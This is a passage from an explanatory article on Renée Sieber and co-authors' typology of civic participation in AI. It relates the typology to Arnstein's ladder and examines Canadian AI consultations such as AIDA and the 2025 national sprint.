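# Renée Sieber and co-authors' typology of civic participation in artificial intelligence

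## What did Sieber and her co-authors classify, and how?

*What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* (2025) is a review article in which Renée Sieber, Ana Brandusescu, Suthee Sangiambut and Abigail Adu-Daako sort scholarly writing about public participation in AI into five themes. They find that, with few exceptions, this writing focuses on the process of participation, contains little about whether the public influences the outcome, and leaves the authority of experts unchanged.

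The journal *Environment and Planning B* published the article online in November 2024 and in its 2025 volume. This account is based on the abstract, the authors' other writings and papers that cite the article.

Civic participation means members of the public taking part in decisions, here mainly government decisions about AI. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga note in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) that public bodies now use AI in deciding on benefits and issuing parking fines. The people affected often cannot see how a system reached its result or do anything to change it. People in many disciplines and sectors have called for the public to have a say, but they can mean very different things, from filling in a survey to shutting a system down. The review by Sieber and her co-authors aims to separate these meanings.

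Sieber, a professor at McGill University in Montreal, works to make the design of AI systems less top-down and more democratic, according to McGill University's *Having Tough Conversations About AI Ethics* (2025). Brandusescu studies the public and private governance of AI, mainly in terms of political power and privatization, according to a profile at OpenGlobalRights. Before that she led research on the Open Data Barometer, a survey of how governments publish and use open data, according to a McGill Library event page. Adu-Daako has written with Sieber on what makes civic engagement meaningful, and Sangiambut worked with the other three on a companion review. Sieber, at least, takes a position on AI. "I do think we should resist certain AI systems," she told McGill in 2025, after helping to organise a symposium in Paris on participatory AI that had resistance as one of its three subjects.

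### Arnstein's ladder

The idea that participation comes in degrees of power is much older than AI policy. Sherry Arnstein set it out in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She defined citizen participation as "a categorical term for citizen power", meaning a redistribution of power to include people so far excluded from politics and the economy. Her ladder ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result, and groups them into three bands.

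| Rung | Band | What citizens get |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full managerial power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A majority of the decision-making seats |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The ability to negotiate and trade with officials |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A chance to advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A chance to give opinions, with no assurance that they will count |
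| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information, which mostly flows one way |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Treatment, as if residents themselves were the problem |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | A seat on a rubber-stamp committee |

Consultation is only halfway up Arnstein's ladder, in the band she called tokenism. This matters for AI because, as Brandusescu and Reia observe in *Artificial Intelligence in the City* (2022), participation between citizens and the state often stops at public consultations, the passive collection of opinions and freedom-of-information requests. Arnstein thought surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings were a legitimate step, but a sham when officials offer nothing beyond them.

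Two of her cases show the difference. In New Haven, officials drafted a proposal for a Model Cities grant without the residents, then called a large meeting and asked for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. They presented the vote as proof of participation. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents answered that the same shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. Both cities consulted residents, but the answers changed the plan only in Denver. A procedure's name therefore does not settle whether it is tokenistic, meaning that it appears to include people but gives them no influence on the decision.

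Arnstein also noticed that people can ask only for what they know is possible. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women answered without knowing their other options. Had they known that a free health insurance plan was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. A resident has the same difficulty when a city asks her about an AI system she has never heard of.

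Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder is a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries, and that neither the powerless nor the powerful form a single bloc. Officials could hire poor residents onto a programme's staff at any rung, either to use their skills or to co-opt them. The ladder also leaves out the obstacles to climbing it, including racism and paternalism among officials and the difficulty residents face in organising a representative group amid distrust.

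### Participation in AI and participation through AI

Participation in AI means the public influencing whether and how an AI system is built, bought, used or withdrawn. In 2024, for instance, Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union convened a panel of 60 Belgians to give their views on AI and on the EU's role in developing and regulating it, according to the OECD's *What can governments do?* (2026).

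Participation through AI means using AI to gather or process what the public says on any subject. In a conference abstract, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation with Artificial Intelligence*, Sieber gives the example of urban planners who run social media posts through a classification algorithm to learn what residents feel. These residents have no say over the algorithm and may not know that the planners are consulting them.

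The review covers both, since one of its five themes concerns participation that AI itself mediates. Distinguishing them helps readers avoid counting a city's new chatbot as evidence that the public has gained some control over AI. Participation through AI may not give people much influence even over the subject being discussed. In the chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, the OECD reports a consensus in the literature that such tools cannot repair the disconnection between participation exercises and the decisions they are supposed to inform. For example, software that sorts ten thousand comments in an afternoon lets officials gauge public opinion faster, but they are still as free to ignore it as before.

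In co-design, a form of participation in AI, affected people work with developers to design a system. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, cite a food-delivery nonprofit whose community members decided together what its matching algorithm should prioritise. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) argues that involving citizens and local stakeholders in the design can reveal biases and harms before deployment.

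Co-design can fall on different rungs of Arnstein's ladder. People who decide what an algorithm should optimise have something close to a partnership with its developers, while people who comment on screen layouts after the government has signed the contract are consulted at best. Even when co-design gives participants a lot of influence, the decision to have a system at all may have been made without them.

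### Why another review, and what its method can show

Sieber and her co-authors gave two kinds of reason for a new review, one about the technology and one about the scholarship.

They argue that AI impedes meaningful participation in three ways, particularly in cities. First, AI is opaque. Murray-Rust and colleagues explain that people can follow an ordinary bureaucratic decision, however complicated, and so have some hope of getting an unfair one corrected, whereas an automated decision may rest on a private supplier's product and on datasets from several sources, which even experts struggle to understand. Second, AI is mutable. A system can change after its release, so residents who examined it in spring may find by autumn that their objections concern a version no longer in use. Third, AI demands resources, and a neighbourhood association has fewer of them than the public bodies that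 buy AI tools. Those bodies, in turn, often have fewer than the companies selling the tools, as Silvana Fumega observes in the collection that Brandusescu and Reia edited.

In an earlier workshop proposal for FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, Sieber and Brandusescu wrote that labeling AI unknowable to nearly everyone can itself place it "beyond scrutiny" for the public. On that view, opacity is partly technical and partly an excuse, so better explanations of a model would remove only some of the barrier.

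Many earlier systematic reviews drew on research about smart cities, which run services on sensors, data and networked software. Murray-Rust and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe a prevailing smart-city outlook in which citizens are consumers of services and have no part in designing them. Reviewers who read only this research could easily conclude that participation involves nothing more. Sieber and colleagues therefore added research from public policy, communication and, with some emphasis, computer science, which supplies the methods for building AI systems.

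In a structured literature analysis, Sieber and her co-authors started from over 3,000 articles and used a sequence of manual and automated steps to sort authors' work on participation into the five themes. The abstract gives 3,000 as the starting number, and such processes usually discard most of the articles they start with. Wildemann and Ambach's statement that the team "reviewed" that many articles can therefore mislead. The companion review examined about 2,500 articles and selected about 100 documents for close reading, though nothing in the abstract suggests that the proportions were the same here.

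Sieber and her co-authors classified published writing. Their typology therefore describes how scholars think and argue about participation in AI, but it cannot show how often real exercises are tokenistic, because published work is a poor sample of practice. A city may hold a dozen hearings that no academic writes up, while one famous project attracts many papers, and some papers propose methods that nobody has tried. To measure tokenism, a researcher would have to sample actual exercises and follow each one through to the decision.

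Arnstein was assessing actual exercises when she judged that the vast majority of Model Cities programmes stood at placation or lower. The OECD's 2023 survey on trust instead measured expectations, and fewer than one person in three expected their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. Those expectations may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The review's finding, Arnstein's judgement and the survey all point toward participation without much influence, but the review cannot confirm the other two, and neither of them can confirm the review's finding.

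The central finding, that authors "seemed not to challenge the status quo," is suitably cautious, since it also depends on interpretation. Another team might classify some of the same articles differently. It is also hard to tell why an article doesn't mention political power. An engineer writing about clustering public comments may leave it out because she accepts existing arrangements, or simply because the paper is about clustering. The pattern is still useful to know, because anyone who designs a public exercise from this literature will find more help with collecting views than with making them affect decisions.

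### How the project developed

The article followed several years of work by the same people. In 2021 Sieber and Brandusescu ran the FAccT workshop on civic empowerment in the development and deployment of AI systems, and wrote a final report on it. In the proposal, they criticised "stakeholder engagement", the usual way the field of AI ethics imagined citizens taking part, arguing that it could give citizens representation instead of influence. Getting someone from a civil society organisation onto an AI oversight board is fairly easy, but it is much harder for citizens to gain enough political power to affect what the board's parent institution builds or buys. They planned to draft a questionnaire that developers, governments and civic technology groups could use to gauge the level of civic empowerment in an AI system, as a supplement to audits and risk assessments.

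In February 2022, Brandusescu and Jess Reia held an online symposium on AI in cities, and the essay collection followed that year. Sieber wrote one essay on political power and another, with Adu-Daako, on meaningful engagement. The second essay cites a paper by all four authors, "Who is the human engaging in AI?", which was then under review at the journal *Public Understanding of Science*. The paper appeared in 2024 as *Who are the publics engaging in AI?* and reviews how scholars define the different groups that people may mean by "the public".

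Between the essays and the two published reviews, Sieber proposed an AI version of Arnstein's ladder for a 2023 conference of geographers, where she planned to modify and extend the original rung by rung. She does not list the new rungs in the conference abstract, but she does explain her worry that cities might use AI to engage their residents "or perhaps dissuade, pacify or control" them. Others took up the ladder at about the same time. *Power and Public Participation in AI* (2023) uses it to compare power across participation efforts, and *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for a "Right to AI", combines it with nine case studies to build a four-tier model.

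The 2024–25 review differs in form from all of these. Its five themes sort authors' accounts of participation by what each author takes participation to be: a by-product of automating government, something that AI mediates, a matter of quantification, a technocratic route to trust, or a meaningful activity. Only the last theme's name is explicitly evaluative. A ladder, by contrast, ranks kinds of participation by how much power citizens hold, so anyone who uses it has to say how much power they hold in a given case.

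## What are the five kinds of participation?

The first column of the table lists the five themes as Sieber and colleagues worded them in their abstract. The other columns are an interpretation, applied to an invented example in which a city that owns thousands of flats adopts software to rank its tenants' repair requests by urgency. Scholars with different ideas of participation would expect different things of the tenants.

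| Theme | What the tenants do | What the city or its supplier gains | Who decides how to rank repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Participation as a natural byproduct of automating government" | Request repairs through an app | Faster processing and a record of demand | The housing department |
| "Participation facilitated through the medium of AI" | Tell a chatbot what they think of the repair service | A quick summary of thousands of comments | The housing department |
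| "Participation in AI as quantification" | Rate each finished repair from one to five | Data for adjusting the software | The supplier and the department, who choose what to count |
| "Participation as a technocracy of trust" | Attend a demonstration of software that experts have already approved | Public acceptance | The department and its experts |
| "Participation as meaningful" | Help decide whether to use the software and what it should put first | Knowledge of the buildings, and a system that tenants have agreed to | The tenants and the department together |

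### A natural byproduct of automating government

The word "byproduct" suggests that some authors expect participation to follow when a government automates a service, without anyone arranging it. A tenant who reports a broken boiler through the app has contacted the city and given it information, so an annual report might count her as an "engaged resident". But she only wanted her boiler fixed, and she had no say in how the software ranked her request.

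Sangiambut and Sieber, who also co-wrote the review, had already studied a similar assumption in *The V in VGI* (2016). They examined Canadian city apps that collect volunteered geographic information, which is location data supplied by members of the public. They distinguished citizens, who engage with government on political issues for a collective good, from consumers, who look to the state for services that suit their own interests. After interviewing people responsible for three apps, they concluded that a consumer-friendly app may give residents more choice but does not ensure civic participation, which is left to the contributor.

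Officials may also deliberately present automation as engagement. *Data-Driven Participation*, a paper on algorithms and cities, examines why local planners adopt and increasingly automate volunteered data as a form of citizen engagement.

Some residents use reporting systems more than others. Sangiambut and Sieber cite an analysis of New York City's 311 service for non-emergency requests. Residents of areas with more home ownership reported more problems, although those areas probably had less graffiti and noise. If tenants in the invented city differ in a similar way, software that learns from past requests could favour the buildings whose tenants complain most, even if nobody intended it to.

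### Facilitated through the medium of AI

The second theme, participation through AI, is the easiest to illustrate from the authors' other writings. Besides the analysis of social media posts, Sieber mentions planners who use chatbots to elicit public input. *Human-Centered AI for Democracy* (Mariani, Sacco and colleagues, 2026) adds real-time translation and software that extracts key points or groups comments by subject. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) says that governments around the world already use AI to analyse large volumes of citizen input. It argues that this strengthens participation only if it helps governments listen without replacing democratic judgement.

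Residents can take part without knowing it. In their essay for Brandusescu and Reia's collection, Adu-Daako and Sieber contrast scraping opinions from social media, which is passive participation, with actively asking for feedback on a public health project. They report disagreement over whether passive participation can be meaningful.

In the same collection, Pamela Robinson, a professor of urban planning, describes cases where residents know they are being consulted but don't know that software will read their answers. Local governments must by law consult the public on many matters, and evaluating written comments takes a lot of labour, so some municipalities are experimenting with natural language processing, software that analyses text. In 2016, Canada's Privy Council Office also tried it on public feedback about national security laws.

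Robinson points out that people who write to a councillor or speak at a town hall probably expect a person to consider what they say. If they learn afterwards that software was used instead, they may lose trust in the decision. She wants municipalities to consider disclosing their use of such tools, and to require the same of the consultants who often run these exercises for them.

Disclosure may change what people say, since we might phrase a question differently for a machine, as Robinson also notes. A tenant in the invented city who knows she is typing to a chatbot might enter "mould, bathroom" and leave out that three neighbours have the same problem. Whoever sets up the software's categories also affects what officials hear before they make the decision. If the categories are heating, plumbing and lifts, a complaint that the ranking is unfair may end up under "other".

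Much of software's appeal is that it can include many more voices. Murray-Rust and colleagues credit the review with observing that this scale, which often arises because AI systems are transnational, can conflict with the needs of local participation.

### Quantification

"Quantification" is the hardest of the five names to interpret. It probably means that the public takes part by supplying things a system can count or learn from, such as ratings, labels or location traces. The companion review, *Who are the publics engaging in AI?*, lends this some support by referring to the publics' role in producing and optimising AI. So does the earlier study of apps, in which Sangiambut and Sieber chose a Toronto cycling app as their example of a consumer-centric design because it used cyclists' route data to improve a service. The name could also refer to measuring participation itself, by counting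 comments or attendance.

On the first reading, tenants do affect the software, because their scores change which repairs come first if the supplier adjusts the ranking to raise the average rating. That may be more influence than they would get from a chatbot whose summary nobody reads. But the supplier chose the question, and tenants can't use a score to object that the city is measuring the wrong thing. A tenant who has waited eight months has no finished repair to rate, so the average could rise while her request stays at the bottom of the list.

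Silvana Fumega's essay in Brandusescu and Reia's collection asks more generally who is missing from the data that governments use to make decisions, and which problems therefore never come up for discussion. Collecting more ratings from the same tenants would not help answer either question.

### A technocracy of trust

Technocracy is government by technical experts. Presumably, in a "technocracy of trust," experts design and approve a system, and participation serves to make the public trust it.

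Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) later wrote in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that governments use public trust to justify pursuing AI innovation, even where people have good reason for distrust, and that trust is often reduced to public acceptance that safety will be inclusive. They cite the companion review for both remarks, which are therefore better evidence of how they think about trust than of what they included in this theme.

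Brandusescu and Sieber also cite a 2024 survey by the communications firm Edelman, in which 54 per cent of Canadians rejected AI innovation and 17 per cent embraced it. They think some of the distrust is legitimate, because marginalised and low-income people are likely to suffer the harms of AI, including lost jobs and more surveillance. An official who attributes the distrust to ignorance will probably respond with explanations and demonstrations, but better explanations would not reduce those harms.

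In an essay about trust and gender, also in Brandusescu and Reia's collection, Chenai Chair distinguishes people invited into a "trust circle" to question a new tool from people expected to trust it. In the invented city, the experts who tested the software belong to the first group and the tenants at the demonstration belong to the second.

A city can reasonably want the public's trust, and Brandusescu and Sieber write that public consultation is important for increasing trust in AI and lowering scepticism. The more useful test is how the city responds if tenants leave the demonstration unconvinced. It might change the software or drop it, which would show that their trust was a real condition for going ahead. It might instead hold a second demonstration to try again to persuade them.

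### Meaningful participation

Participation is meaningful when it can change the decision, including by stopping a system. In the invented city, tenants would join the discussion before the housing department signed a contract. They might decide that damp in a child's bedroom should be fixed before a broken lift, or that staff should keep ranking requests by hand. The department would learn things about its buildings that aren't in any dataset. It would also give up some control, which isn't implied by the names of the other four kinds.

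### Process without influence

Sieber and colleagues write that, with few exceptions, authors left the experts in charge and focused on the process of participation without giving participants influence. They add that AI helped them focus on process.

Process here means everything that leads up to a decision, such as whom officials invite and how staff record the answers. Influence is the difference this makes to the decision. A researcher studying process might report that 4,000 tenants used the invented city's chatbot, in nine languages, and that the software sorted their comments as accurately as staff would have. One studying influence would ask whether the city changed the ranking as a result, and whether it would have acted differently if the tenants had said the opposite.

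One likely reason AI would encourage a focus on process is that AI does much of the process, though this is an interpretation. Software can translate and sort comments, and researchers can test how well it does this in a few weeks. Finding out whether residents changed a council's mind can take years and requires access to people who may not want to talk about it.

Related work describes similar gaps. In a 2022 essay, Adu-Daako and Sieber observed that many definitions of civic engagement emphasise benefits to the state, and that the discussion neglects how it benefits the public. Mariani and colleagues find little empirical research on how participation shapes AI systems. Neither work independently confirms the gaps, since the essay shares two authors with the review, and Mariani and colleagues cite Sieber and her co-authors among their sources for the gap.

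Sieber and colleagues conclude that meaningful participation requires careful attention, including "recognition of neoliberal intent and power differentials". In the app study, Sangiambut and Sieber associate neoliberal government with outsourcing, market-based decisions and residents who act as individual consumers. A tenant acting as a consumer can complain that her repair is late, but whether the city should have bought the software at all is a question for citizens acting together.

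The finding does not show that experts should have less authority over everything. Most tenants would presumably want a gas engineer to decide how dangerous a leak is. But how to weigh a broken lift against a damp bedroom depends on whose hardship matters more, and an engineer has no special competence to settle that. An article that does not question expert authority is therefore more open to criticism when the experts are making value judgments like this one.

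### Why the themes are not rungs

The themes do not give citizens steadily more power from first to last, unlike the rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Tenants who talk to a chatbot have no more power than tenants who use the repair app, and those who attend the demonstration may have less than those whose ratings alter the ranking. Only the last theme is where it would be on such a ladder.

Because the themes sort authors' accounts, they can also separate two descriptions of the same exercise. Sangiambut and Sieber give the example of FixMyStreet, a service for reporting local problems such as potholes. King and Brown described it in 2007 as empowerment, "raising the volume of the citizen's voice". Baykurt replied in 2012 that such apps may make service requests more efficient but create a brief, individual relationship with government and neglect collective action. These two accounts could easily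 belong to different themes, although FixMyStreet would have only one place on the ladder, based on the power it gives its users.

For the same reason, consultation and co-design don't belong to any one theme. A consultation is participation through the medium of AI if a chatbot conducts it, part of a technocracy of trust if its purpose is to reassure people, and meaningful if the answers can change the plan. Co-design might be quantification, with tenants assigning points to leaks, lifts and damp for the software to average. Developers might instead use it to win acceptance, on the theory that people rarely reject what they helped to make. Even then, the co-design is meaningful if the tenants can reject the result.

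### Do the themes exclude one another?

Categories exclude one another most reliably when they all answer the same question, as the age bands on a form do. The names of the themes seem to answer several:

- "Byproduct" concerns how participation comes about.
- "Medium of AI" concerns the means.
- "Quantification" concerns the form that people's contributions take.
- "Technocracy of trust" concerns who is in charge and what they want from the public.
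- "Meaningful" concerns the effect.

A single exercise could therefore fit all five kinds. Suppose the invented city automates its repair requests, has a chatbot question everyone who files one, turns the answers into satisfaction scores and publishes the scores to reassure the public. That exercise fits four of the kinds. It also fits the fifth, meaningful participation, if the city lets tenants set a minimum score and promises to withdraw the software when satisfaction falls below it.

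Real projects also mix the themes. Mariani and colleagues describe Deliberating with AI, an online tool that uses machine learning to help participants agree on evaluation criteria and shape the logic of AI models. This is both participation through AI and participation in AI, and it could be meaningful if an organisation had to use the result. In Wildemann and Ambach's experiment, 91.7 per cent of 205 participants agreed to donate their conversations with a Swiss ballot chatbot to train an open-source model. That looks like quantification, though Wildemann and Ambach present this kind of donation as a creative form of democratic participation.

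Overlapping themes can still be useful for describing a literature. A reviewer can assign each article to its dominant theme or use one article to illustrate several. The overlap matters more for counting articles, because each theme's share would depend on how the reviewer handled articles that fit more than one.

Sangiambut and Sieber had this problem with only two categories. They chose a budget app as citizen-centric, the cycling app as consumer-centric and a service-request app as a hybrid. In interviews, they found some citizen-centric thinking behind all three, sometimes in conflict with a consumer-centric outlook. They also found the categories hard to tell apart without interviews, and reviewers who classify articles usually have only the text.

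### Is "meaningful" the same sort of category?

In actual exercises, "meaningful" participation can overlap with the other four kinds. Their names leave open whether participation changes anything, while "meaningful" implies that it does. A chatbot consultation, for example, can be meaningful if officials have to act on the answers. Someone assessing an exercise would do better to ask separately what form the participation takes and how much influence it gives people.

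The fifth theme fits better as a description of articles, because a reviewer can record an author's idea of participation without endorsing it. But the reviewers also apply their own judgement outside the fifth theme, since few authors would describe their work as promoting a technocracy of trust.

How to read the overall finding also depends on what puts an article in the fifth theme. If the article has to argue for real public influence, the theme and the "few exceptions" may be nearly the same articles, and the finding partly repeats the classification. If it only has to discuss meaningful participation, the theme could include many articles that leave the experts in charge. This second possibility is realistic, because Adu-Daako and Sieber's essay reports that the literature they read had a lot of discussion of what makes civic engagement meaningful but very few recommendations for improving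 it.

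## When is participation more than a token?

In their 2022 essay for Brandusescu and Reia's collection, Adu-Daako and Sieber gather the tests that researchers use to judge whether civic engagement is meaningful. They amount to six questions:

- How much power and control do people have over the process?
- What feedback do they get?
- How early do they enter? People can usually change more while a project is still an idea or a design than when it is nearly ready to launch.
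- Which issue is open to them? Contesting predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime, is probably more potent than participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money.
- Which channel do organisers use? The options range from chatbots and data harvesting to citizens' juries and working groups. Some are so close to everyday dealings with government that they may not be meaningful participation at all.
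- Whom do organisers invite? Choosing people by citizenship or jurisdiction can leave out some of those affected.

The tests can conflict. Participatory budgeting may give residents a binding vote on a modest sum, while a hearing on predictive policing may address a far more serious issue but give them no vote. Power matters most, because passing the other five tests only makes influence more likely. A city can convene a citizens' jury early, on an important issue and with well-chosen members, and still ignore its verdict.

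Some researchers have turned such tests into checklists for organisers or into evaluations to carry out afterwards. But Adu-Daako and Sieber found few recommendations for improving engagement. A city can learn from a checklist that it is consulting people too late, but the checklist gives it no reason to start earlier. The two authors end by calling for practical strategies to empower the public, but they don't propose any.

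### Who counts as the public?

The companion review, *Who are the publics engaging in AI?*, addresses whom to invite. Sieber and her three co-authors used an algorithm to generate their search terms. They found a lack of definitions and many ways of framing the public, with different politics and different assumptions about people's expertise and what they can contribute.

Sieber and her co-authors conclude that categorising publics is an act of power. Suppose a welfare agency wants the public's view of software that flags possible fraud. If it defines "the public" as users of its website, it will hear from people who can already claim online. If it means taxpayers, it will hear more about savings. If it means people affected by the software, it will hear from claimants who were wrongly flagged. These groups could judge the same system differently, so the agency influences the verdict when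 it decides whom to invite.

Organisers have to draw a line somewhere, so using this power is not in itself an abuse. But they can at least say where the line is and let people dispute it.

In their 2025 article, Brandusescu and Sieber include both the general public and the people and groups AI affects among the participants. They warn that digital data tends to favour privileged populations over refugees, migrants and stateless people. A broad definition of participants avoids excluding people at the start, but organisers still have to decide whose view should prevail if most residents like a system and most of the people it assesses do not.

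### Refusing the offered process

The six tests assume that a government has offered people a way to take part. In "Raw political power in civic engagement with AI", another essay in Brandusescu and Reia's collection, Sieber argues that meaningful participation sometimes means rejecting the process on offer.

Sieber's main example is facial recognition. She writes that a public with enough political power could ban the city's police from using it. Meaningful participation might then mean compelling the city to audit police software for hidden facial recognition, and withholding money for any software it cannot audit. She thinks only details like these can settle what counts as meaningful. She also rejects the view, which she hears among AI ethics researchers, that local government is irrelevant because AI is global.

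Paris Marx, who writes about technology and cities, makes a similar point in the same collection. Marx concludes that an organised public has to force governments to act, citing the opposition to Sidewalk Toronto, a planned high-tech district, and to Amazon's proposed second headquarters in New York.

Sieber goes beyond organised pressure, noting that Black abolitionists in the United States used violence tactically and suggesting that countering the more destructive elements of AI may take "a little bit of vandalism". She does not say how to judge when damage would be justified or who would decide. Her case for refusal does not depend on vandalism, since people can boycott a consultation or campaign for a ban without it.

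Sieber gives two examples of participation that she says shook powerful companies. One is New York City's task force on automated decision systems, which included members of civil society. She concedes that it was not ultimately successful and that its public participation had significant problems, but argues that its existence and civil society's place on it were still "huge shocks to the private sector". That is possible, but she names no company that changed its behaviour. The example also fits awkwardly with her definition of meaningful participation as engagement that is "actionable". It is better evidence that people can gain seats on such a body and still have little power.

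The other example needs correcting. Sieber writes that a coalition of the UK's data protection regulator, the campaign group Big Brother Watch, students and parents halted the use of Clearview AI's facial recognition in a Scottish school district. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a different account in its letter to the council, *North Ayrshire Council's use of Facial Recognition Technology in its schools*. On 6 September 2021, the council introduced facial recognition at lunch tills in nine schools with 2,569 pupils. People raised concerns in the media and with the ICO, which met the council on 21 October. The next day, the council told the ICO it had paused the system, and by 11 November it had deleted all the pupils' facial templates.

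The company CRB Cunninghams had installed the system, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish schools' canteen facial recognition 'likely infringed' GDPR*. Sieber cites a news story about a fine for Clearview AI, so she may have merged two cases. The ICO was also acting as a regulator with legal powers over the council, not as a partner in a campaign.

The corrected case still supports part of her argument. The council had offered families a kind of participation by asking older pupils and the parents of younger ones for consent. But it wrote on the form that a new method "is being introduced", as though the matter were settled. The ICO thought families might have felt compelled to agree, and so were unlikely to have consented freely. Objections made outside the council's process achieved more than the forms did, but data protection law supported those objections. The ICO also did not rule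 out facial recognition in schools. In *Using FRT in schools* (2023), it said the technology could be lawful "with appropriate assessment and care".

### How Canada consulted on its AI bill

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was Canada's first attempt at a general law on AI. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also covered consumer privacy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that drafted it, also has the job of making Canadian industry more competitive.

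Brandusescu and Sieber report that the government held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it. ISED then held over 300 invitation-only meetings on the bill, of which nine, or about 3 per cent, were with members of civil society. These figures cover all of Bill C-27, not only AIDA. They show who had access and don't measure influence, but groups without access will find it hard to have any influence.

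In 2018, ISED held 30 roundtables with 580 participants on what became the Digital Charter, a statement of principles for the digital economy. ISED organised the discussions around making Canada "a nation of innovators". They took place four years before AI appeared in any federal bill, and ISED did not ask participants about the legislation the government later wrote.

AIDA does badly on most of Adu-Daako and Sieber's tests. ISED brought in outsiders after it had written the bill, by invitation and in closed meetings. It was not open about who took part and how, so the public could not check what effect the meetings had. In *Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), a brief to the parliamentary committee studying the bill, Brandusescu and Sieber wrote that ISED had largely excluded civil society and labour organisations from consultation on the drafting.

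In their 2025 article, Brandusescu and Sieber argue that AIDA's missed opportunities, including this one, delayed it so much that it failed. Delay probably contributed, but the immediate cause was the suspension of Parliament in January 2025, which ended 25 other bills as well. Businesses had also criticised AIDA.

The minister proposed amendments in response to some of the critics' objections, and the criticism slowed the bill down. This supports Sieber's point that people can affect a decision without waiting for a good invitation. It also shows a limit of that approach, since the critics could help stop a weak law but could not get the stronger one that many of them wanted, and Canada ended up with neither.

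### What Brandusescu and Sieber would do instead

Brandusescu and Sieber want a future AI act to include a right to public participation in decisions about developing and using AI systems, starting as early as possible. They list several forms that governments have already tried, including citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies and permanent mini-publics. In each, a group of ordinary people learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations.

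Because taking part takes time and money, Sieber and co-authors want governments to reduce the differences in resources between participants, for instance by paying members of citizens' assemblies. They also want participants to be free to refuse to have generative AI summarise their discussions, since what they say may be used for further training.

Their most demanding proposal is that the public should influence decisions to ban or withdraw AI systems such as autonomous weapons and facial recognition. Most consultations are about how to use a system well, which presupposes that it will be used.

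These proposals partly fill the gap that Adu-Daako and Sieber found in the literature, but they do not specify who makes the final decision. Brandusescu and Sieber's phrase "significant influence" could mean that a minister must follow an assembly's recommendation to ban a system, must explain publicly why not, or must only read it. If the minister only had to read it, the assembly would be consultation in Arnstein's sense, even if the government paid its members well.

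### The 2025 sprint and the People's Consultation

In October 2025, the Canadian government consulted the public on AI again, in a 30-day "national sprint" on a new AI strategy with an online survey and a task force of experts. Sieber and Brandusescu criticised the task force in the press as too focused on industry, according to McGill University's *McGill Geographers Weigh In on Canada's AI Task Force* (2025). In a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM, a spokesperson for Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, defended the task force's members as diverse. They included people from a public sector union and the First Nations Technology Council, as well as from AI companies, a bank and a venture capital firm.

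Sieber and Brandusescu then signed an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025), along with more than 160 other organisations and individuals. The signatories asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey, which they said used leading language and put business interests first. They called the exercise a "pseudo-consultation" and declined to take part. Sieber and Brandusescu did not necessarily agree with every point in the letter, so it is weaker evidence of their views than their own writing. But Sieber had recommended this kind of refusal three years earlier.

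The refusal did not lead to the extension. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* gives 31 October as the closing date and reports more than 11,000 participants, 35 per cent of them from IT, technology and cybersecurity. This suggests a drawback of refusing, since the answers then come even more from people who are comfortable with the process.

Some of the groups behind the letter set up an alternative, the People's Consultation on AI, which asked whether Canada should adopt AI as well as how. In *Civil society launches People's Consultation on AI today* (2026), the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association and its partners also objected that AI, rather than officials, was assessing the answers to the government's survey. People could make a basic or expert submission or hold a small community gathering, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI launched as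 antidote to Canada's 30-day rapid sprint* (2026).

The People's Consultation on AI attracted 65 submissions, the same news outlet reported in *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. One submission can represent many people, so the figure can't be compared directly with 11,000 participants. Still, the consultation did better on the choice of issue than on reach, and its organisers had no power to make the government act on the results.

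The government released its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. The Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences had taken part in the consultation, and in *Federation's response to Canada's new National AI Strategy* (2026) it welcomed the priority the strategy gives to trust. Taking part may have had some effect, or the government may have planned to emphasise trust anyway.

### Is broad participation too slow?

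AI changes quickly, and a government that deliberates for a year may regulate outdated systems. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told the Canadian Press that he liked the urgency of the 30-day sprint because Canada was not keeping up.

Brandusescu and Sieber accept that broad participation causes delay, but argue that it is cost-effective and produces richer solutions, which address current harms and anticipate new ones. For the claim that it is cost-effective, they cite the European AI & Society Fund, which is not a neutral source because it supports civil society groups.

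A better reply is that limiting consultation did not bring quick results in Canada. The government drafted AIDA without public consultation, and two and a half years later there was still no law. The sprint did not produce a quick strategy either. Solomon had promised one by the end of 2025, and it came out five months late. The letter's signatories wanted a deadline that would have fallen four months before the release, though officials would also have needed time to read the answers.

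Some protections are too urgent to wait for an assembly. In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Taylor Owen, a McGill professor who sat on the task force, suggests reviving and amending two earlier bills, on online harms and consumer privacy, to deal with immediate dangers. He would use the time gained for further public consultation. He also mentions the option of standing citizens' assemblies, so that the government wouldn't have to recruit a new group for every question.

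### Do lay people know enough?

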